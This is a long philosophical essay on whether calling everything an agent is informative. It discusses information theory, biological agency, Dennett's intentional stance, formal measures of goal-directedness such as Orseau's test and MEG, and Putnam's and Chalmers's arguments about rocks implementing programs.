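The claim that everything is an agent can be informative even if, once you accept it, being told that a particular stone is an agent adds nothing. If Goff's particles really choose what to do, the world is very different from how most physicists imagine it, and finding that out would be a great discovery. The version of the universal view that relies on utility functions can't be a discovery of that kind, because it follows from a proof that would hold however the world had turned out.

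### How many bits the word carries

Suppose that a share $p$ of all things are agents. Someone picks a thing at random and tells you, truthfully, that it is an agent. The message gives you

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. If one thing in 1,024 is an agent, you get 10 bits. If everything is an agent, you get none.

| Share of things that are agents | Bits from hearing "it is an agent" | Average bits from asking |
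|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| all | 0 | 0 |

The last column also counts the times when the answer is no. It shows that a very narrow concept isn't very informative either, because when agents are rare, the answer is nearly always the "no" you expected. Asking whether things are agents is most useful when about half of them are, and useless when all or none of them are.

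These figures depend on what counts as a thing. If one of ten things is an agent, hearing which one gives you 3.3 bits. But ten things form 1,023 collections. If we count every collection as a thing and the same one is still the only agent, the message gives you almost exactly 10 bits, although nothing in the room has changed. So we have to settle what the word "agent" might have applied to before we can say how informative it is. This isn't true of the universal view, because if everything is an agent, the answer is zero however we count.

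### Causes that are always present

Two bakeries on the same street sell the same bread at the same price, and one of them goes bankrupt. If both are agents, agency can't explain why only one failed, because a cause that is present in every case can't explain why one case differs from another.

Something present in every case can still be a cause. Fire investigators don't report that a building contained oxygen, because every building that burns down does. Yet a lack of oxygen explains why a candle goes out under a glass, since we can compare it with a candle that has plenty of air. If everything is an agent, we can never make such a comparison for agency, because nothing lacks it.

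### Why mass is different

All these complaints seem to apply to mass, yet physicists could hardly do without the concept. All ordinary matter has mass, including the stone, the thermostat and the stranger, so nobody learns anything from hearing that a stone has it.

The concept of mass is useful because things have different amounts of it and because laws connect those amounts with other things we care about. Acceleration equals force divided by mass, so a force of 10 newtons accelerates a two-kilogram trolley at 5 metres per second squared but a five-kilogram trolley at only 2. Both trolleys have mass, and the difference in their masses explains the difference in how they move. You can also weigh the trolleys beforehand and predict their accelerations without seeing them move.

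Differences in the amount of agency aren't enough to make the concept explanatory. If someone gave every object a serial number, the objects would have different numbers, but the numbers would explain nothing because they don't appear in any law.

The objection therefore defeats any yes-or-no concept that is true of everything, but it doesn't defeat a quantity that varies. If agency came in eight equally common grades, learning a thing's grade would give you 3 bits of information, even though everything had one. A defender who treats agency this way needs a scale on which things differ, a way to find a thing's place on the scale without simply looking at the behaviour they want to explain, and laws that use the result.

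Several people have begun to work out a scale of agency. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that a thing is goal-directed when a larger field guides it, as polarised light from the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles got lost. On this account, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom, but it isn't an agent, because the gravitational field lies outside it. A bacterium is an agent to some extent, since some of its parts guide others. How much agency a thing has depends on the number and depth of the fields nested inside it.

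This is a real scale, or perhaps two. One system might have twelve internal fields in two layers and another might have five fields in five layers, so a single ranking requires deciding whether number or depth matters more. As for laws, Babcock and McShea say their theory explains goal-directedness once someone has observed it but doesn't predict which things will show it.

Richard Watson (2023) thinks that organisms can be more agential than their parts, in a quantifiable sense, if they give up short-term gains for long-term ones and have learned to do so through changes in how their parts are related. On this view, one at least knows what one would have to measure.

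Levin and Resnik suggest comparing what an engineer puts into a system with what comes out. In one experiment, a 24-hour stimulus set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate. They take so large an effect from so small an input as a sign that the engineer is using the tissue's own ability to solve problems. The measure needs some further condition, though, because a dropped match can burn down a forest, and that isn't evidence that the forest can solve problems. Presumably the outcome has to be a specific one that the system can still reach when something gets in the way. They also say that detecting agency depends on the observer's skill, so a novice and an expert may reach different results, as they would not when reading kitchen scales.

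On their scale, some matter has zero intelligence, because even the lowest degree of intelligence requires a system to keep working towards a goal and to be able to reach it from different starting points. A thermostat meets this requirement, but a chunk of granite doesn't. This position is more modest than Levin's in 2022, when he wrote that a minimal kind of goal-directedness is present throughout physics.

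### The dispute in biology

Biologists are having a similar argument about living things. Some hold that every organism, with or without a nervous system, directs itself towards goals, and that evolutionary theory has neglected this. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call the idea a concept without a research programme.

They present its supporters with a dilemma. If an organism's goals are just the outcomes that natural selection favoured in its ancestors, then "agency" is another word for adaptation, which biologists already study extensively. If its goals are something else, biologists need a way to detect them other than by observing what the organism does. People can report their goals, but a stem cell can't. If it fails to specialise and dies, biologists can't tell from its behaviour alone whether dying was its goal. Some philosophers reply that a goal is a state that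 a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. But that definition would seem to make death a goal of animals, since they reach it from every starting point, and likewise staying close to the ground, which they also do reliably.

Intuitions about what is good for an animal don't help either. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die shortly after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. The frenzy looks self-destructive, but whether it is adaptive depends on how many offspring these males have.

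DiFrisco and Gawne also object to citing agency as a cause. One example is the claim that a wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing it. Nobody can remove the agency and check whether the wound still heals, and the claim doesn't help explain why healing sometimes goes wrong.

Critics who raise this objection don't think it helps to say that agency comes in degrees. Birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but those dinosaurs couldn't fly a little, just as a single brick isn't slightly a house. This argument doesn't count against a scale of agency on which some things have none.

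The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, thinks his opponents have made a category error, because agency is a phenomenon for biologists to explain, not a rival to their existing explanations. Nobody complains that "photosynthesis" is an empty word because one could talk about light absorption and electrons instead. He also makes the charge of emptiness against his opponents. Biologists can call it adaptive whether a hungry fox chases a hare, saves its strength or stays with its cubs, so "adaptation as such predicts nothing". He would like a theory of how the fox weighs hunger against danger and settles conflicts between its goals, and he thinks a theory of agency could aim to provide one.

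Ball is right that a phenomenon can be real even though smaller mechanisms produce it. But "photosynthesis" distinguishes oaks from mushrooms, whereas a capacity that every organism has doesn't distinguish any organism from another. To be useful within biology, his theory would still have to describe how foxes, hares and bacteria differ in setting and ranking their goals. His point about adaptation is a fair criticism of anyone who merely uses the word, but biologists can go further and count offspring, as they can with *Antechinus*.

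Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets a stricter standard than Ball. He thinks a scientifically respectable account must give agency a place among causes and show that explanations need it. Levin and Resnik ask for less. They accept that some chemical mechanism always underlies what tissue does, but they say knowing the chemistry didn't lead anyone to results such as the regrown leg. Researchers found these by treating tissue as a problem solver and intervening to see what it could do. This is the kind of evidence DiFrisco and Gawne ask for. Its strength depends on whether biologists who thought only about mechanisms would have found the same things just as quickly, which is hard to know.

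In a 2023 paper, which the forum post *Concepts of agency in biology* summarises, the philosopher Samir Okasha identified two motives biologists have for using the concept of agency. Some writers want to say what sets organisms apart from organs and species as well as from rocks. Others find it useful to reason as if an organism were an agent when working out why its behaviour evolved.

The objection is a problem only for the attempt to say what is special about organisms. This requires a concept that excludes other things, and Okasha couldn't find one that excludes the right things. The closest was the AI researchers' notion of something that senses its surroundings and responds flexibly, but individual cells and the immune system do that too. People who only reason *as if* organisms were agents don't need the concept to exclude anything. A biologist may suppose that a mother rat kills a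 malformed pup because she doesn't want to waste resources on it. If this leads to true predictions about rats, it doesn't matter how many other things one could think about this way.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, look for a middle position. They imagine moving a biological entity to a random spot in its normal environment. A bacterium or a beehive would usually carry on and reproduce, but a gene or a liver wouldn't, because it works only in a particular place within something larger. They therefore count the bacterium and the hive, but not the gene or the liver, as candidates for having goals. They still accept saying that the heart is for pumping blood as a convenient shorthand. Levin and Dennett had accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of talking about goals. Bourrat and Barron partly agree, but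 think that ascribing goals to everything, or "teleophilia", is at least as counterproductive.

The dispute continues. When Quanta Magazine (2026) covered it in July, DiFrisco maintained that agency is a psychological concept for describing human behaviour, and that biologists who apply it to all life risk suggesting that all life is secretly self-aware.

### Hammers and door closers

In social theory, the French sociologist Bruno Latour complained in 2005 that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a door closer could. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), explain that he and his followers count anything that makes a difference as an actor. A door closer counts because people would leave the door open without it.

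Within a single study, this concept does exclude some things. A sociologist might find that the door closer affects how warm the lobby is but the colour of the door doesn't. Across all possible studies, though, the concept excludes almost nothing, because nearly everything makes a difference to something. It is then hard to distinguish from the very broad sense of agency in which a stone acts on the ground by landing on it.

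Latour's critics worry that treating non-humans as agents obscures human responsibility. The sociologist Monica Casper argued in 1994 that it might deflect attention from the power and accountability of humans. In *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), Andreas Malm, who writes about the history of fossil fuels, reserves agency for beings that can form intentions. He thinks that if coal and carbon dioxide are agents alongside the people who chose to burn the coal, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for global warming. Timaite and Castelle similarly worry that companies could blame their AI models for harm the models do.

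A follower of Latour can reply that something, such as a door closer, can act without being answerable for what it does. This is a good defence of the definition, but it concedes that Latour's "actor" lacks answerability, the part of agency that Casper and Malm care about. Readers who hear that coal is an actor and start to blame it have been misled by conceptual stretching.

The anthropologist Laura Ahearn would reject the comparison with mass. She wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Timaite and Castelle agree, because they think agency is something people attribute to others in particular social settings. They mention a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't. But something can depend on people's attitudes and still be measurable. The price of a house depends on what people will pay, and economists measure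 prices and find regularities in them. So Ahearn needs a further reason to think agency can't be measured. If she has one, defenders of the universal view lose their best reply.

### Whether all versions of the view are equally exposed

The claim that everything has some degree of agency is best placed to meet this objection, because it is already about amounts. But if everything has some agency, saying that a stone has some is as uninformative as saying that it is an agent. Only the amounts are informative, and nobody has yet provided both a scale for measuring them and laws that use it.

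Anything can be described as an agent, so we learn nothing about a particular thing by learning that it can be. Daniel Dennett's example is a lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay exactly where it is. The claim is still useful as a warning to researchers that finding a goal that fits a thing's behavior is not, by itself, evidence that the thing has that goal. A defender can admit that everything has some description as an agent and still ask which of these descriptions are worth using.

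The claim that every aggregate is an agent is the most vulnerable to this objection. A quantity can in principle belong to arbitrary collections, as mass does. Any aggregate has a mass, however scattered its members are, and the trio's mass would be useful to anyone who had to fly all three somewhere. But there is a rule for working out that mass, which is to add up the masses of the members. A defender of the aggregate claim needs a similar rule for agency.

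Addition gives absurd results. If a stone had a millionth of the agency of the stranger in Lima, a heap of two million stones would have twice her agency. We could instead give each collection the agency of the member that has the most. The trio would then have as much agency as the stranger, but we would learn nothing new from this. Or we could say, with Watson, that a collection's agency depends on how its parts are related. That seems the most sensible rule, but the parts of the trio aren't related in any way that matters, so the trio as a whole could well have none.

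## Agency as the description that predicts best

If every collection of things can be described as an agent, one way to give the concept content again is to count something as an agent only to the extent that this description predicts its behavior better, or more briefly, than some alternative description. A stone then no longer qualifies just because somebody can write down a utility function for it. But how much of an agent something is now depends on which alternative is used for comparison, and perhaps also on who makes the comparison.

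### The lectern

The proposal goes back to Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you predict its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. In Philosophy Now, Dennett applies this stance to a thermostat, which "wants" to keep a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about the current one, and to a chess computer, which "knows" the rules.

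Dennett saw that the intentional stance is too easy to take. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the lectern in his lecture room as a perfectly rational agent that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He dismisses this description because it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. Everybody knew the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its belief and desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

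The lectern's desire has the same fault as a rubber-stamp function, since someone had to know the lectern's behaviour before choosing the desire. Even guessed in advance, the desire would be no use, because "things stay where they are unless something moves them" predicts the lectern equally well and also applies to the chairs. By contrast, you can learn a chess computer's goal from the rules of chess before the game starts, and nobody sitting at the board could predict a move by tracing currents through the chips.

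However, if we compare the agent description with every possible rival, nothing is an agent. A being with unlimited time and information could take the physical stance, track every particle in a chess player's body and predict her moves exactly, and no account of her beliefs and desires could do better. So the comparison also has to consider either the time a prediction takes or the length of the description behind it.

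### Patterns that shorten the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which black squares alternate with white ones. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. The other option is to state the rule and then list the exceptions. If the printer got 1 per cent of the dots wrong, there are nine exceptions, and locating each takes about 10 bits, so listing them takes roughly 90 bits. If the printer got half the dots wrong, stating the rule saves nothing, and the picture has no pattern left.

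Beliefs and desires are real in this sense. If you know that a woman wants to catch the 8.15 train, you can predict most of her morning without a list of her muscle movements, though you'll get a few details wrong, as with the misprinted dots. Attributing a desire to the lectern doesn't shorten its description, because "it stays put" is already about as short as a description can be.

Realists about the mind think that having a belief is like having a virus, whereas interpretationists think it is more like having style. Dennett agrees with the realists that there are facts about what people believe, but he agrees with the interpretationists that we discover those facts by interpreting what people do, not by looking for an object in their heads.

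### Devices against agents

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees what goes into a system, $x$, and what comes out, $y$, and considers two hypotheses equally likely. If the system is a device, it follows some function $d$ that gives the probability of each output after any history. The observer doesn't know which function, so she averages over all those she considers possible, giving each a weight $w_d$:

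$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x).$$

If the system is an agent, it has some utility function $u$ and usually takes the best action for it, but sometimes slips. She averages over the possible utility functions in the same way to get $M_g(y \mid x)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

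One natural choice is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit of length. To take invented numbers, suppose the best device description takes 40 bits, the best agent description takes 25, and both fit everything the system has done. Ignoring all other descriptions, the odds in favour of the agent description are $2^{-25}$ to $2^{-40}$, or $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ to 1.

Wrong predictions also add bits. Suppose the system chose among four actions a hundred times, and the goal predicts only ninety of the choices. An observer who gives the predicted action a 90 per cent chance and divides the rest equally among the other three needs about 63 more bits to record the choices. This brings the agent description to about 88 bits, so the 40-bit device description is much shorter.

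Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says a thrown stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The last example is a network from AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

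The short description of the Go program as trying to win lets you predict its next move only if you can work out which moves are good, and most people can't. The calculation assumes that the observer can do this planning effortlessly.

### Six paths through a maze

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze containing red, green, blue and magenta balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. With four possible moves in each of the 24 situations this allows, there are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic devices.

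The scores below measure how badly each hypothesis predicted the path, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring hypothesis by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
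| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

Most of these results match what a person watching would probably think. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. But the result for the path that changes goal depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. Its agent score is 30.3 when agents can change goals. When each agent has to keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1, and the path counts as a device's.

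The random path shows that the better of two descriptions may still be poor. An observer who gave each of the four moves a one-in-four chance would score $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, which beats both. On the path along the walls, the triangle may seem to want to avoid them, an impression that Orseau and colleagues think fades once someone states the simple rule it follows. They may be right, but the calculation couldn't have identified that goal anyway, since it wasn't one of the four goals it included.

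### What happens when any goal is allowed

The result in the maze depends in large part on the short list of goals. Suppose instead that the observer accepts any goal that can be written as a computer program, and that both kinds of description perfectly fit some deterministic behaviour. Then the length of the shortest device description, $\ell_d$, and the length of the shortest agent description, $\ell_a$, cannot differ by much.

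A planning program turns a goal into behaviour. Attach one to an agent description, and the result is a device description. If the planner takes $c$ bits, then $\ell_d \le \ell_a + c$. Orseau and colleagues point this out themselves. One can also go the other way with a rubber-stamp function, by taking any device description and adding "the goal is to do exactly this". If the addition takes $k$ bits, then $\ell_a \le \ell_d + k$. Together,

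$$-k \le \ell_d - \ell_a \le c.$$

The odds in favour of the agent description can therefore never exceed $2^c$ to 1, and the odds against it can never exceed $2^k$ to 1. The added instruction is short, so $k$ is small. If it takes 10 bits, the odds against agency never exceed about 1,000 to 1 for a stone, a lectern or anything else. With no restriction on goals, the method can't firmly rule out agency in anything.

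Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing device descriptions for the time they take to run. This loosens the upper limit, because a device description that has to plan is slow as well as long. However, agent descriptions still get no penalty for planning time, so now everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but they offer no principle for choosing that factor. In the toy calculation, doubling alone would raise the agent description's penalty from 25 bits to 50, and the 40-bit device would win by $2^{10}$ to 1.

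### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, instead of with predictions based on a mechanism. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and the test is whether the hypothesis that it wants the cheese helps to predict which way it goes.

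A real mouse may be bad at getting what it wants, so the measure has to allow for every level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions, $\Pi_U$, that assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. They then pick the member that best predicts the mouse's actual policy $\pi$, and subtract the score for guessing:

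$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{PA}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{PA}_D$ is whatever it directly depends on, and $|D|$ is the number of options. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Guessing scores $\ln \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

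A constant utility function, which fits every policy, no longer makes anything an agent. If every outcome has the utility $k$, the only achievable average is $k$, and the most random policy that achieves it is pure guessing. The two logarithms are then equal, so for every policy

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \frac{1}{|D|} - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right] = 0.$$

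The falling stone scores zero as well if the model gives it only one option, since $\log 1 = 0$.

The rubber-stamp function is harder to rule out. It makes a deterministic policy the only best one, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely best policy gets the maximum MEG score. When they don't know a system's goal, they take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions. If that class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic system is as goal-directed as possible. They accept this, and note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. They therefore choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as where the mouse ends up, and allow only utility functions of those targets.

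This sometimes works for the thermostat that reads cold or warm and then acts once. In the well-insulated room, each of the four policies suits some preference among temperatures, so all four get the maximum score, including the one that heats only when the room is warm. In the draughty room, the next temperature depends only on the action. A heater jammed on still gets the maximum there, but the ordinary thermostat's MEG is zero if the two readings are equally common, because no preference between warm and cold predicts its actions better than guessing.

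Few people would call the jammed heater more goal-directed than the thermostat. The definition allows us to correct the thermostat's score by adding the thermometer reading to the target variables. But in the draughty room, we can then infer the action from the reading and the outcome, so every deterministic policy again gets the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes blew it off course. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its MEG. They then widened the target area from one square to four. The agent's MEG for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched over possible goals instead, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than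 the official one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the measure using mice in stranger situations. One mouse lives in a maze with no cheese, so all its routes are equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching. MEG is therefore zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour ties for the highest score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because they all have zero goal-directedness. Another mouse "collects" a black hole that will swallow it wherever it goes. Every policy again has the same utility, so MEG is zero unless the modeller counts falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes.

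Their better objection is about how finely to describe goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Two goals that call for the same actions in every situation tested get the same MEG, so the measure can't distinguish them. Putting a different piece of cheese in the maze could help show which goal the mouse has, but someone has to think of that alternative first.

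Using the measure also requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so watching the system isn't enough. The measure describes behaviour only in the situations that come up, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so end up in different situations.

MEG also doesn't exclude arbitrary collections, because it adds up over decisions. Suppose the thermostat in the insulated room and the stranger in Lima each make one choice between two options and get the maximum score of 0.69. If the trio of stone, thermostat and stranger is assigned the sum of the thermostat's and stranger's goals, it scores 1.39, twice as much as the stranger alone. MacDermott and colleagues say larger decision problems offer more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. That is reasonable for one mouse making many choices, but it means a high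 score doesn't show that there is a single agent.

### Asking only whether an interpretation is consistent

Other researchers drop the contest between descriptions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* takes a machine whose physical workings we already know and asks whether someone can consistently read its internal states as beliefs. Let $m$ be the machine's present state, $i$ its next input and $m'$ the state that follows. An interpretation assigns each state a belief $\psi(m)$ about a hidden world, and it has to satisfy

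$$\psi(m') = f\big(\psi(m), \omega(m), i\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \omega(m) = \text{best}\big(\psi(m)\big),$$

where $f$ updates a belief by Bayes' rule, $\omega(m)$ is what the machine does, and "best" picks the optimal action for that belief and some reward. The beliefs needn't be true, and the hidden world needn't exist. A machine can reason consistently about a world quite unlike the one around it.

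The paper describes a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. One can read this number as the probability that the world is in the first of two possible conditions. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. This is the optimal rule for a certain decision problem. On this approach, an agent is the machine together with an interpretation.

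Any deterministic machine can meet the consistency requirement. We can imagine a hidden world that always has the same state as the machine and changes in the same way with each input. If we interpret each state of the machine as certainty about the matching state of that world, and use the rubber-stamp function to reward whatever the machine does there, then the machine's beliefs update correctly and its actions are optimal.

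*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its sequel consider only a system's policy, meaning how it behaves, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer invents an environment that the system might believe it is in, and an event that counts as success. The system passes if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* reports that every system passes for some environment, perhaps a trivial one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is the *only* best one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment in which a single departure from it leads to "doom", where success never comes. A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one, because it does only as well as the average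 of the policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well or better.

Beliefs attributed in this way can be peculiar. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a robot has already succeeded and is in a room where button A would bring success again. Otherwise it has failed and is in an identical-looking room where only button B would work. Since one success is enough, it should press B. An observer can then treat the robot as certain that it is in the second room, even though that room is less likely. McGregor and colleagues show that such beliefs can always update by Bayes' rule, provided the update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet.

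They take their results to cast doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. The results do show that behaviour never rules agency out, but Bayes' rule can favour one hypothesis without ruling out the other. A fair coin and one heavily weighted towards heads can both produce any sequence of tosses, yet 95 heads in 100 tosses is strong evidence for the weighted coin. The theorem does show that the method depends on the weights given to different goals. We know how likely each coin is to land heads, but the observer has to decide in advance how plausible each goal is, including the goal of behaving exactly as the system does in order to avoid doom.

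McGregor and colleagues' framework determines which beliefs and goals an observer may attribute to a system, but not which attributions are better. They admit that this is a crucial omission, since Dennett's point was that some attributions are much more useful than others. They suspect that considering limits on memory and computing power would help fill the gap. Among policies with no memory, for instance, the single best policy can be a random one, so being uniquely best is no longer equivalent to being deterministic.

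### Whether it depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues accept that their result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. For example, someone who knows only that the bacterium usually ends up near sugar may find "it wants sugar" the best description. A biologist knows that it swims straight while the sugar is increasing and tumbles in a random direction when the sugar decreases. That rule is also short, so for her the bacterium is about as borderline as a thermostat, even though the bacterium hasn't changed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every system with inputs and outputs counts as having a goal only relative to a reference frame. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

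More evidence need not settle this disagreement, though it often brings people who start with different opinions to agree. In the toy calculation, the 25-bit and 40-bit descriptions both fit everything the system has done. If both go on fitting, the odds stay at $2^{15}$ to 1 however long anyone watches. An observer whose language reversed the two lengths would favour the device by the same odds. The two observers would make identical predictions but disagree about whether the system is an agent.

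Dennett answered an earlier form of the worry in *True Believers*. He imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics and have never thought of anyone as having beliefs. A Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer the phone, ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss to dinner, and tell him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn of the steering wheel to reach the same conclusion, and finds the Earthling's success miraculous. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's remark that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The pattern is there even though the Martian can predict without it, since the husband would still arrive with the wine if he took another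 road or stopped at another shop.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pattern exists only in the Earthling's mind. The descriptions an observer needs depend on her abilities, but once we fix a language, whether one description is shorter than another is a matter of fact. Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

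However, the Martian's description is extremely long, so finding a shorter one shows that human behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern has to involve a goal. A shrewder Martian could write a device description of the husband that included a planning program. It would be longer than the Earthling's description by at most the length of the planner, and the two would be almost equally long in a language with a single word for that planner. They would also have nearly the same content, because the device description would say that the husband works by comparing possible actions with a goal. Measuring the descriptions' lengths would not show whether anything in the husband actually does the comparing.

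## Causal and organisational conditions for being an agent

We could test whether the husband who brings home the wine really compares his options with a goal by closing the wine shop and seeing what he does, or by studying how his brain works. Neither test depends on which description of his behaviour predicts best. Both suggest another way to give the concept of an agent content, by requiring that an agent *would* behave differently in other circumstances, or that it has a certain kind of organisation. Philosophers of mind had already tried this remedy on a similar problem, in which a stone seemed to run every computer program.

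### The stone that runs every program

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton without inputs, a simple program made up of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Many people hoped to show that a brain has a mind because it runs the right program. Putnam concluded that running a program isn't enough for having a mind, because otherwise a stone running the same program would have one too.

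Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. The example is a stone between 12:00 and 12:07, and a program that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute.

1. The stone is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings acts on it like a ticking clock.
2. Group together all the total states that the stone passes through in the first minute and call the group $s_1$. Do the same for each later minute, up to $s_7$. No total state belongs to two groups.
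3. Say that the stone is in state $a$ when its total state belongs to $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and in state $b$ when it belongs to $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
4. Let $a$ stand for A and $b$ for B.

The stone now goes through the sequence abababa, as the program requires. For a different program, we only have to group the minutes differently. John Searle similarly claimed that one could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

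Putnam's mapping does nothing except list the program's steps, and whoever writes it must already know those steps and what the stone did. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that, by the same logic, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could run any program, with each number standing for one step.

Chalmers replies that a program specifies more than what happens on one run. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the stone would have entered total states outside all seven groups, so its being in state $a$ doesn't reliably lead to state $b$. The program may also have states C and D that never come up in those seven minutes. To run the program, the stone must be disposed to go from C to D if it were ever in C, but Putnam's mapping doesn't pair C with any state of the stone. At best, the stone matches a trace of the program, as a videotape of your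 life matches its events but can't respond to anything new.

However, Chalmers shows that his reply isn't enough by itself. A stone might contain a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it, such as marks on the stone. With the dial at 1, we can pair the clock's ticks with the program's steps from its starting state. With the dial at 2, we can pair them with the steps that begin at C, and further dial positions can cover any remaining states. All the required "would" statements are then true, so the stone runs the program after all. Chalmers infers that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only go through a fixed sequence.

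Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of every input so far, it meets all the conditions for running the second machine's program. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, but doesn't see how to avoid it while treating each state as a single unit.

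His solution is to describe programs whose states have several components, and to require each component to correspond to a separate region of the object, with the regions influencing one another as the program specifies. An object could fake this only if every region kept a record of what every other region had done. A fake with three components would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, times as large as at the start, which no stone could be.

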